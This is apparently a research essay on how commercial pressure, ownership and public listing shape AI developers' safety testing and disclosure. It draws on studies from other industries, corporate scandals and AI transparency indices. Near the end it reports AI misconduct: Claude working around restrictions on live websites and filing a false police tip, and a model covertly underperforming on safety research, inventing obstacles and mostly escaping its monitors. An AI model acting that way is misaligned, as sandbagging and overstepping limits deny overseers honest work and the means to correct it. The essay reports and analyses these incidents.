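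Even on a hosted model, a patch helps only if the harm builds up slowly. A flaw that does $1 million of damage a day costs $10 million if the developer fixes it in ten days, but if one user exploits a flaw in a single attack that does $10 billion of damage, a patch the next morning is too late to prevent any of it. A patch after release is also too late for harm during testing, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

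A small software release is also a poor comparison for a new frontier model. Mozilla could leave out one unfinished feature, but a model gains many abilities together in training, and its developer can't easily hold back one of them, such as hacking, until the next version. The developer can still limit who uses the model or what it connects to, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-4o before its new voice features were ready.

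Repairs to AI models are also less certain than repairs to ordinary software. A programmer can often find the faulty line of code and check that the correction works, but when a developer trains a model to refuse a dangerous request, users may still get the same answer by rewording it. Even in ordinary software, an urgent fix can introduce new faults (*Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?*, 2017).

Austin's model may apply better to AI than the model of patching does. Firefox automatically reported its crashes to Mozilla, but someone who gets an AI model's help with a weapon will not report it. A chief executive can more easily see that a release was late than that a tester skipped the second round of checks. Safety staff may care more about quality than most programmers do, which would make them more willing to admit a delay. They would be even more willing if competitors were openly delaying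 too, because a late release would then look less like a failure.

Being able to fix a model quickly helps only if its developer is willing to do it, as xAI's slow response to Grok's images showed.

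## What do other high-growth and high-pressure firms show about safety and concealment?

Economists and political scientists have tested whether financial pressure and deadlines harm people in industries where harm is recorded. American employers have to record workplace injuries, Medicare's records show which nursing home patients die, and drug regulators track medicines that turn out to be dangerous. Software companies rarely keep comparable counts of the people their bugs hurt.

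### Injuries and profit forecasts

Investors compare a listed company's reported profits with stock market analysts' forecasts. A company that exactly meets the forecast, or beats it by a tiny amount, has often made a special effort to do so. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compares injuries at such companies with injuries at companies that missed their forecasts or beat them comfortably. It uses 35,350 yearly records from individual shops, factories and other sites belonging to 868 companies.

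*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, a 2017 research summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that companies that only just met their earnings forecasts had an injury rate about 12% higher than other companies. The extra injuries coincided with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. This makes it plausible that the effort to meet the forecast caused them, but companies that barely meet a forecast may also be worse run in other ways. Companies that missed their forecasts may have felt just as much pressure, so the result concerns what companies did to meet a target more than how hard investors pushed them.

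Many executives say they would make this kind of cut. *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2006) reports a 2003 survey of 401 senior financial executives. If profits were about to fall short, 80% would reduce discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55.3% would delay a new project even if that sacrificed some of the company's value. Asked about a project clearly worth more than it cost, the executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the company would still meet its profit forecast, but at 59% if the project made it miss by ten cents a share.

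The executives surveyed by Graham and colleagues were much less willing to adjust the accounts than to change ordinary business decisions. One explained that auditors can question an accounting choice but can't easily challenge a business decision. Shortening a safety test is such a decision, because it saves time and money and leaves nothing in the accounts for an auditor to dispute. However, only 10.4% of the executives approached replied, and the survey records what they said they would do, not what they did.

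Analysts may also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at companies with more analyst coverage, especially where internal governance is weak and few workers belong to unions. Managers with more analysts on their earnings calls were also more likely to discuss safety. Analysts can therefore stop managers from cutting corners by asking questions, even though the targets they create can tempt managers to do so.

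### Two opposite results from private equity

Private equity firms buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and try to sell them at a profit some years later. Between 2000 and 2017 they bought 1,674 of about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes in the United States. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examines 4.2 million patients whose short stays in nursing homes were paid for by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans.

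The homes took in healthier patients after a buyout, which hides any decline in care. A comparison that did not adjust for most of this change found that the death rate, during the stay and the following 90 days, rose by only about 2%. Gupta and colleagues then used distance to account for the change, because patients tend to go to the closest home. Whether a private equity firm owns that home has little to do with how ill the patient is, so distance works somewhat like a lottery. This method showed that going to a private equity home raised the risk of death by 11%. If 150 of every 1,000 patients would have died anyway, that is about 16 more deaths per 1,000.

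After a private equity buyout, nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. The homes employed more registered nurses, and the sickest patients seem to have received care as good as before. Most of the additional deaths were among patients at lower risk, who may depend more on the assistants. The homes' interest payments more than tripled. The firms chose which homes to buy, so the result may not apply to homes they passed over. A smaller study in Ohio found little decline in quality, but it did not examine deaths.

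Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that private equity buyouts made workplaces safer. They followed 13,452 sites belonging to 244 listed companies that private equity firms took over between 1997 and 2007. Compared with similar sites in the same industry, injuries per employee fell by 11.1% to 15.0% between the four years before the buyout and the four years after. Surprise government inspections also found fewer violations, so the new owners were probably not just hiding injuries.

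Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners monitored operations more closely, including accidents in some cases. Injuries fell more at companies that many analysts had followed or that had many shareholders who traded frequently, and less when the buyer had taken on more debt. Cohn and colleagues suggest that leaving the stock market may have freed managers from short-term targets, which would fit Caskey and Ozel's results, but they call this explanation speculative.

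### Who sees the danger and who pays

Many workplace injuries cost the employer money through compensation, fines, lost days and trouble recruiting. Companies whose injury rates fell further after a buyout were also more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable outcome for a private equity owner. A nursing home loses much less when its care gets worse. The government provides 75% of the average home's revenue, patients choose mostly by distance, and published quality ratings have little effect on demand. Quality fell mainly at the homes that relied most on Medicare.

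Caskey and Ozel found a similar pattern among employers. The link between injuries and barely met forecasts was weaker in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, in heavily unionised industries, and at companies with large government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

| Setting | Who can see the danger | Who pays for the harm | Effect on safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
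| Workplaces after a buyout | Workers, managers and inspectors | Partly the employer | Better |
| Restaurants after a buyout | Inspectors and, to some extent, diners | Partly the restaurant, through lost custom | Better health ratings |
| Nursing homes after a buyout | Staff, but patients judge quality poorly | Mostly the patients | Worse |
| Companies that barely meet a profit forecast | Workers, but seldom investors | Partly the employer, often much later | Worse, though less so where injuries cost the employer more |

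The restaurant result comes from research that Cohn and colleagues cite. Competition may matter too. Gupta and colleagues cite a study in which private equity owners increased nurse staffing where nursing homes had many competitors and reduced it where they had few.

The explanation draws on only four settings, and nobody has tested it across many industries. But it suggests that investors, like customers, will push a developer harder to fix broken code than to stop its model helping with attacks on strangers. Those strangers are in a worse position than the nursing home patients, who had some choice of home and whose deaths appear in a public record.

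### Rushed drug approvals and rushed science

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had deadlines for deciding on new drugs, and it could lose fees from drug companies if it missed too many. The FDA has no shareholders, but its staff, like the programmers in Austin's model, face a more certain penalty for lateness than for poor work.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that the FDA's drug approvals piled up just before its deadlines. Among 337 approved drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, a prominent safety warning on the label, as other drugs. Their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. If 5% of the other drugs received a black-box warning, the 3.27 figure would mean that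 about 15% of those approved just before a deadline did.

The FDA disputed an earlier study by Carpenter and found mistakes in its data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that, after corrections, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors can change the result. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, reanalysed the 2012 study with what they considered cleaner data and more controls, and concluded that the link between deadlines and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which was a party to the dispute, but his criticism of the earlier data had already proved partly right.

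Larger samples suggest that haste does some harm. NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020) summarises work by Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li on 3,312 American drug applications and 4,871 European ones. Regulators approve unusually many drugs in December and before other holidays, and those drugs are later linked to more hospital stays and deaths. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews lead to between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They found no sign that the December drugs were harder to assess. They also argue that formal deadlines can't explain the December surge, because those deadlines fall at different times for different drugs. Reviewers seem to have been trying to finish pending work before going on leave.

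Racing against competitors can lower the quality of work, as a deadline can. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish gets most of the credit, and a public database scores every structure on how well it fits the experimental data. As a measure of each structure's importance, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations it would attract, using what scientists already knew about the protein before the work began. Structures near the top of the predicted citation ranking took over two months less to finish than those near the bottom, and their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, which is roughly the distance from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to its bottom quarter.

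Hill and Stein checked whether important proteins might just be harder to study by looking at publicly funded groups that were set up to fill gaps in the database and cared less about publishing first. Among these groups, quality fell less as importance rose, which suggests that competition caused much of the decline. In a survey experiment, scientists in several fields also said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks if they expected strong competition.

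Later teams repaired most of the damage by solving the same structures again. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, and doing it carefully the first time would have been cheaper.

### Why private companies can hide problems

These studies reveal little about concealment because they rely on harm that companies and regulators recorded. Fraud research is a better guide, although it mostly concerns lies to investors. Pollman (2020), in *Private Company Lies*, applies a standard framework in which people commit fraud when they are under pressure, have the opportunity and can justify it to themselves. She argues that start-ups often provide all three conditions. Many are close to running out of money, they don't have to publish accounts, and their founders must persuade people to believe in something that doesn't exist yet.

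Pollman lists companies that misled people in different ways. Employees at the human resources company Zenefits cheated on mandatory compliance training. Hampton Creek, which made egg-free mayonnaise, secretly bought its own products from supermarkets and raised money on sales figures that included the purchases. When a former employee of the office company WeWork gave reporters a document showing that the company was missing its financial goals, WeWork reported the leak to federal prosecutors and sued.

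Venture capitalists are in a good position to catch such behaviour because they see more of a company's finances than other outsiders and often sit on its board, but their incentives to look hard are mixed. Pollman quotes one from Andreessen Horowitz, who said that all they really cared about was "at bats per home run", or how often an investment returns more than ten times its cost. If a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 companies, one investment that grows thirtyfold brings in $300 million and pays for all the rest. A fraud costs the fund at most $10 million, much less than it would lose by missing that investment.

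Regulators also know less about private companies than about public ones. American law forbids fraud in selling any company's shares, but detailed reporting rules apply mainly to public companies. Winship (2020), in *Private Company Fraud*, argues that as fewer companies go public, authorities lose information they need to detect and punish fraud.

### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos at 19 and said it could run blood tests on a single drop. The company raised more than $700 million, and its valuation passed $9 billion. According to employees, it ran the vast majority of its tests on other manufacturers' machines, and its own devices gave unreliable results. The SEC, the US securities regulator, found that Holmes and another executive had told investors to expect more than $100 million in revenue in 2014, but Theranos made only about $100,000 that year.

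At Theranos, Elizabeth Holmes kept each team's information separate, so few people could see the whole deception, but laboratory staff could see enough to know that patients were receiving inaccurate test results. The board included famous former statesmen but few people who understood blood testing. Holmes allegedly misled the directors, who could not have outvoted her anyway because her shares carried a supermajority of the votes.

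Pollman notes that many venture capitalists declined to invest in Theranos when Elizabeth Holmes refused to give details of the technology. She raised the money from wealthy individuals who asked for less information. The venture firms' caution protected their own funds but nobody else, because an investor who declines to invest has no duty to warn patients.

Employees and a newspaper exposed Theranos. Staff talked to the Wall Street Journal, which published its first report in October 2015. Erika Cheung, a former laboratory worker, complained to the federal agency that supervises medical laboratories, and its inspectors reported in January 2016 that practices at the company's California laboratory put patients in immediate danger. In 2018 Elizabeth Holmes, the founder, settled the SEC's fraud charges. In 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges that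 concerned patients.

### Uber's self-driving cars

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing the road with a bicycle. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, published its findings in November 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her, and Uber's engineers had not designed it to expect pedestrians away from a crossing. Uber had also switched off the car manufacturer's emergency braking while its own system was driving, and built in a one-second delay before hard braking to prevent false alarms. The human operator, who was the last protection, was looking at her phone.

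Uber's managers knew about most of these choices because they had made them. Some months earlier they had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. They could check on operators by watching recordings from inside the car, but rarely did. The Information later reported that five days before the crash a manager, Robbie Miller, had emailed executives, any of whom could have taken the cars off the road, to warn that the cars were often in accidents and that operators needed better training.

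The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and said Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash. It also criticised Arizona for weak supervision. Uber had moved its cars there in December 2016, after California revoked their registrations because the company would not apply for a testing permit. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

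Founder control is a poor explanation here. Investors had forced out Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick as chief executive in June 2017, and the company had abolished its high-vote shares by the time of the crash. The new management had inherited an expensive programme that trailed its main competitor, Waymo, so staff had strong reason to show quick progress. Uber did not hide the crash, and could hardly have done so, but without the NTSB's power to demand records, outsiders might have learned only that the driver was distracted.

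### Cruise

Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The car then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), because its software had not detected that she was underneath.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate its response, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Those who attended the meetings planned to play the full video rather than describe the dragging. In some meetings, a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise also left it out of its description to journalists and its written report to the federal road safety regulator.

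Anyone in those meetings could have corrected the omission in one sentence, and General Motors, which owned most of Cruise, could have insisted on a correction. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor judgement, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, and did not find that the company's leaders had set out to deceive regulators. But Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation.

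California's motor vehicle department learned about the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Within two months the chief executive and co-founder, Kyle Vogt, had resigned and the company had dismissed nine other managers. Cruise paid about $2 million in federal penalties, but losing its permits and the public's trust hurt it far more. General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on them. If investors had foreseen this, they would have wanted full disclosure on the first morning.

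### The cases nobody hears about

Theranos's founder controlled the company, Uber had just removed its founder, and Cruise was a subsidiary of an established carmaker. That disasters occurred under such different ownership is a reason to doubt that any single structure causes or prevents them, but these cases can't show which structure is safest. Suppose founders control 60% of start-ups. About 60% of start-up scandals would then involve founder control even if it made no difference. To measure its effect, researchers would need to know how often companies with and without founder control get into trouble, including companies that never make the news. Pollman acknowledges that nobody can know how common fraud is among private companies.

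Famous cases also came to light in unusual ways. A blood test can be repeated on another machine, and a car crash leaves a victim, a video and a police report. If an AI developer skips a test of a model, there may be no trace outside the company, and if the model later helps a criminal, investigators may never connect the crime to the skipped test.

Journalists, employees and government agencies exposed these three companies, while investors and directors did not. But the same bias hides good behaviour. When a director persuades a chief executive to postpone a dangerous launch, there is no crash to investigate, and both have good reasons to keep the argument private.

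## How much do developers disclose, and does ownership explain the difference?

A developer that tests its models carefully has a reason to publish the results, because outsiders can't otherwise tell it from a careless one. In a simple economic model, this incentive leads almost every company to disclose. In practice, some AI developers disclose a lot and others almost nothing, and later versions of the economic model help explain why.

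### Why good firms should speak and often don't

Suppose that the quality of developers' safety work is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that each developer knows its own score and can prove it. Customers and regulators at first assume that a silent developer has the average score of 50. Every developer above 50 then publishes its score to avoid being underrated. The remaining silent developers average 25, so those above 25 have a reason to publish too. This repeats until every developer except the very worst has published. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling.

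Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure in 1983. If publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 10 points, one with a score of *t* ends up with *t* − 10 when it publishes. If everyone below *t* stays silent, outsiders value silence at *t*/2. The developer is indifferent when

*t* − 10 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 20.

Developers below 20 therefore stay silent. The threshold is always twice the cost, so a cost of 50 would silence everyone.

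Outsiders may also not know whether a developer ran the test at all, a problem that Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose publishing is free, but only 75 of 100 developers have tested their models. The other 25 have nothing to publish and would score 50 on average. Suppose the 25 tested developers with scores below 33 also stay silent. They average about 17, so the 50 silent developers together average about 33. A developer that scored 33 then gains nothing by publishing, and a developer that scored 10 can be mistaken for one that never ran the test.

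AI developers give commercial and security reasons for not disclosing more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) asked companies how much computing power they had used to train their models. Google answered that exact figures could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. Anthropic called 27 of the index's 100 items proprietary.

Disclosure can also create evidence for a lawsuit. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that a developer may rationally break a law requiring it to disclose its training data, because the penalty is smaller than what it could owe under copyright or privacy law. In California the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, while Anthropic settled a single copyright case for $1.5 billion.

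Lawyers could also give a careful developer the opposite advice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that good records reduce a responsible company's liability, because American courts consider whether it took reasonable care, not just whether it did what its competitors did. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat's owner liable for not carrying a working radio, although most tugboats had none. The argument is persuasive for a developer that can show it ran every sensible test, but the records of one that skipped some would give plaintiffs their best evidence.

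Unravelling also needs an audience that penalises companies for withholding results, and buyers have more reason to notice a missing coding score than a missing test for bioweapons. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of 13 companies had published results on what their models could do, but only four had tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards and found a similar gap. Technical categories appeared in over 90% of cards, while safety-critical ones often appeared in fewer than half.

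Companies' research may be selective for the same reason. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined papers from five large AI companies and six universities. They argue that companies have little incentive to publish findings that could hurt sales or attract regulators. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation and medical use, but the universities' share was only 6%, so commercial incentives can explain only part of the neglect of these topics.

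### Two indices of disclosure and safety

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan and colleagues, is the most detailed measure of what developers publish. It has 100 yes-or-no items on how a company builds a model, what the model can do and how people use it. For the latest edition, from December 2025, two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then challenge their scores.

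Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and fell to 41 in 2025. Changes in method may explain much of the fall, because 55 of the 100 items were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had made several stricter. Companies also cooperated less. Of those the researchers contacted, 74% agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025.

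Some of the fall in scores reflects a real drop in disclosure. OpenAI named Microsoft as its computing supplier in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and Mistral's fell from 55 to 18. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, the highest in the index's history.

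A high score on this index does not necessarily mean good safety disclosure, because about a third of the items concern training data, computing power and other inputs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more relevant here. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent them a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas.

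Anthropic scored highest overall, with a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3), ahead of OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01. Since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) appeared that July, six of the seven companies in both editions have improved at least slightly, while xAI has fallen from 1.23 to 0.65.

The institute says it wants to put reputational pressure on companies that might put profit first. Its grade for information sharing depends partly on whether a company agrees with the institute's own aims. The ten indicators include whether a company reports serious incidents, but also how it lobbies on safety regulation and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. The experts could also weight the indicators as they liked.

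Neither index records whether a company has weakened or removed a commitment without saying so. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments across successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and checked whether each company's own account of the revision mentioned the changes. The accounts did not specifically identify 64% of the important changes, and did not mention 30% even in general terms. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies did not specifically identify 70% of these, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

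Zhu used an AI model for the first round of coding and checked its work alone, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The contrast between companies is easier to verify. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with every revision of its framework since version 2.2, while xAI revised its framework four times without explanation.

### Late and missing system cards

In 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a model without publishing a system card at launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, called it experimental, and published a short model card about three weeks later. Stanford HAI reports that British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that it did not need one because it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in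 July and published its model card six weeks later, after safety researchers at rival companies criticised the omission.

Google and OpenAI both relied on their own definitions of which models needed documentation. A company that decides for itself which models are "experimental" or "frontier" can keep a promise to document every frontier release and still leave customers using an undocumented model. OpenAI reasonably argued that a weaker model adds less danger, but outsiders needed test results to check that GPT-4.1 was weaker.

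The counts published in 2026 concern missing documents more than late ones. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) examined 14 popular image and video generators. Several, including Midjourney and xAI's Grok Imagine, had no public model card. Among those with a card, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety and sexual abuse material. A company without a card may still have safeguards, but the sexualised images that Grok produced that winter showed that xAI's were inadequate.

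AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, are also poorly documented. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that only four of the 30 agents it covers had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The others relied at best on documents about the underlying model. Leon Staufer, the index's lead author, says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that important behaviour comes from an agent's tools, memory and planning as well as from the model.

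Counting model cards can also make disclosure look better than it is. Of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, 99.6% had a model card, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). But the cards varied enormously in quality, and only about three-quarters had any safety-specific fields.

### Ownership beside the scores

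The table shows who controlled each developer when the researchers scored it. The fourth column counts only the Transparency Index's ten items on risks and safeguards, because they are more relevant here than the full 100.

| Developer | Ownership and control | Transparency Index 2025, of 100 | Risks and safeguards, of 10 | Safety Index 2026, information sharing | Safety Index 2026, overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
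| IBM | Listed; no controlling shareholder | 95 | 9 | Not graded | Not graded |
| Anthropic | Private; a trust elects most directors | 46 | 7 | B+ | 2.66 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a listed company; two founders hold about half the votes | 41 | 3 | B− | 2.01 |
| OpenAI | Private; a nonprofit appoints the directors | 35 | 7 | B− | 2.28 |
| DeepSeek | Private; a Chinese hedge fund owns it | 32 | 2 | D− | 0.47 |
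| Meta | Listed; the founder holds most votes | 31 | 1 | D+ | 1.32 |
| Alibaba | Listed | 26 | 0 | D | 0.87 |
| Mistral | Private; founders and outside investors | 18 | 1 | D− | 0.33 |
| xAI | Private; the founder controls it | 14 | 0 | D | 0.65 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Listed since January 2026 | Did not respond | Did not respond | D | 0.88 |

Anthropic and OpenAI, where a trust or a nonprofit elects most of the directors, have the two highest overall grades in the Safety Index. They also disclose more about risks and safeguards than any other developer in the table except IBM, which does not build frontier models. The three developers whose founders hold at least half the votes disclose three, one and zero items.

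This is weak evidence that ownership is the cause. Two companies picked at random from the Safety Index's nine would be the top two once in 36 tries, but those odds overstate the evidence, because anyone who looks for a trait that the top two share will probably find several. Both are based in San Francisco and began with a declared concern about dangerous AI, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Founders who worry about safety may choose an unusual corporate structure and also publish more, even if the structure itself has no effect on disclosure.

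The labels in the table can also mislead. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign site, points out that nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company it controls. If the nonprofit makes OpenAI disclose more, it probably isn't because a separate group of people insists on it.

Changes within a company are a better test of whether ownership explains disclosure, because the company's age, country and founders stay the same. Mark Zuckerberg controlled Meta throughout the three years of the Transparency Index, yet the company fell from first place in 2023 to last among the six companies scored every year. Meta's strategy and newest model changed over that period. OpenAI fell from second place to second-to-last while the same nonprofit controlled it. Founder control and nonprofit control are therefore each compatible with both high and low disclosure.

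Companies with similar owners don't disclose similar things. Google and Meta are both listed companies whose founders have unusual voting power, but they received the same score on only 68 of the 100 items. Google and OpenAI matched on 78, and Anthropic and OpenAI matched on 85. Anthropic disclosed all but two of the items that OpenAI did. Competitors may copy each other's documents or face the same questions from the same customers.

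### Other explanations

The Transparency Index covers 13 companies, including Amazon, Midjourney and two smaller developers that sell to businesses (AI21 Labs and Writer). The published scores are enough to compare several explanations for differences in disclosure. The last column excludes IBM because its score is so high.

| Comparison | Average scores | Average scores without IBM |
| --- | --- | --- |
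| Sells only to businesses / others | 68.0 / 28.6 | 59.0 / 28.6 |
| Wrote its own report for the index / did not | 54.1 / 25.0 | 47.3 / 25.0 |
| Open weights / closed weights | 50.0 / 34.9 | 38.8 / 34.9 |
| Signed the EU code of practice, at least in part / did not | 45.0 / 33.8 | 37.9 / 33.8 |
| Listed / private | 46.4 / 37.1 | 34.3 / 37.1 |
| United States / elsewhere | 43.0 / 35.5 | 36.5 / 35.5 |

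Listed companies scored about nine points higher than private ones, but without IBM they scored three points lower. The result also depends on how one classifies xAI, which was private in 2025 but which Wan and colleagues list among established, publicly traded firms. Counting it as listed makes the averages nearly the same, at 41.0 and 40.4.

Grouping developers by business model produces the largest gap in scores, and the gap remains when IBM is excluded. Companies that build products on a model take on some of its risks, so they ask the developer for documents that ordinary chatbot users would never read. This fits the theory, since these customers can penalize a developer for not disclosing. But the higher-scoring group has only four companies, and one of them, Amazon, scored 39. The group's lead is also largest on training data and computing power. On risks and safeguards, Anthropic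 and OpenAI each scored higher than three of the four.

Part of the gap between companies comes from the scoring method. A company that wrote its own report could include facts it had never published elsewhere, but researchers had to search public documents for companies that didn't. Anthropic did not write a report and still came fourth, so its true position may be higher.

If IBM is excluded, whether a developer releases open weights explains little of the difference in disclosure scores. AI21 Labs scored 66, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose open models are much more widely used, averaged about 30. Anyone can download these models' weights, but doing so doesn't reveal how the developer tested them.

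A developer's home country explains even less, except perhaps for the two Chinese developers, which averaged 29. A Chinese speaker on the research team searched for their documents, but Wan and colleagues caution that some items assume Western ways of dealing with government. A developer's age doesn't explain much either, since IBM is more than a century old and Writer, which came second, was founded in 2020.

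Law may matter more in future. The EU published its code of practice while the researchers were scoring, so signing it can't have caused the higher scores. The Future of Life Institute noted in its 2026 edition that five developers, including Meta and xAI, published fuller frameworks as European and American compliance deadlines approached. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considered it too early to say how the new reporting duties would change how companies handle risk.

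Thirteen companies are too few to distinguish between six explanations, particularly when the same company is the exception to most of them. But neither form of ownership guarantees or prevents disclosure, since listed companies scored from 26 to 95 and private ones from 14 to 72. Wan and colleagues conclude that scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why some companies care more than others.

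Anthropic's listing in November 2026 could provide a better test. If both indices keep the same questions, researchers can compare the company's disclosure before and after the listing with that of developers whose ownership did not change.

### Publishing bad news

In the autumn of 2026, two developers published reports that made them look bad, although the unravelling argument implies that a developer with bad news should keep quiet if it can.

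On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during testing or internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal tests.

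In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. Anthropic was candid with the public about the incident but late in telling the people affected. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

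Anthropic may have published its report partly under pressure. The website owners had their own records and could have disclosed the incidents first. The company was also about to publish its S-1, and investors who learned of the incidents afterwards might have sued over their omission from the risk factors.

OpenAI would have risked less by staying silent, because outsiders could hardly have discovered what it reported on 4 November. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* describes how its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they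 were described as capability research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. It also disclosed that its own monitors mostly missed the behaviour and that it did not find the exact cause, two facts that a company wanting only to reassure people would have left out.

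Reports like these can help a developer's reputation by showing that it looks for problems. They also warn other developers, whose models may have the same fault. But two reports can't show how often companies publish bad news, because outsiders don't know how much the companies withhold.

### When candid companies look worse

Suppose one developer checks 90% of what its agents do and another checks 10%. The first has 20 incidents in a year, finds 18 and publishes them all. The second has 100, finds 10 and publishes those. A newspaper that compared the published counts would call the first developer almost twice as dangerous, even though it had a fifth as many incidents. If customers or investors reacted to those counts, the first developer would have a reason to check less.

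Safety frameworks create a similar problem. Anthropic publishes marked-up revisions, so critics can easily list every promise it has weakened, including its promise to pause. To make the same list for xAI, they have to compare the versions line by line. The Safety Index gave Anthropic its best grade for information sharing but criticised it, along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, for retreating from earlier commitments. Both judgements can be right, because a company can disclose a lot while weakening its promises.

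Companies could reduce this penalty by publishing how much they searched as well as what they found. Anthropic did so when it said how many test records it had searched after the break-in at Hugging Face. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, ask developers to consider who will use a disclosure and for which decision, and to make their reports more consistent and comparable. Incident counts are comparable only if every company says how many tasks it checked and what it counts as an incident.

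Dates would help too. The Philadelphia police could criticise a two-month delay because they could compare the date of the tip with the date Anthropic reported it. System cards rarely include the date testers found a flaw or the date the developer fixed it.

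## What changes when a developer sells shares to the public?

A private developer largely decides what to tell outsiders about safety. Once it lists in the United States, it must also tell investors about the main risks to the company, and they can sue if it misleads them. Two frontier developers listed in 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June, and Anthropic followed on 19 November, so Anthropic has not yet published a quarterly report as a listed company.

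### What US securities law adds

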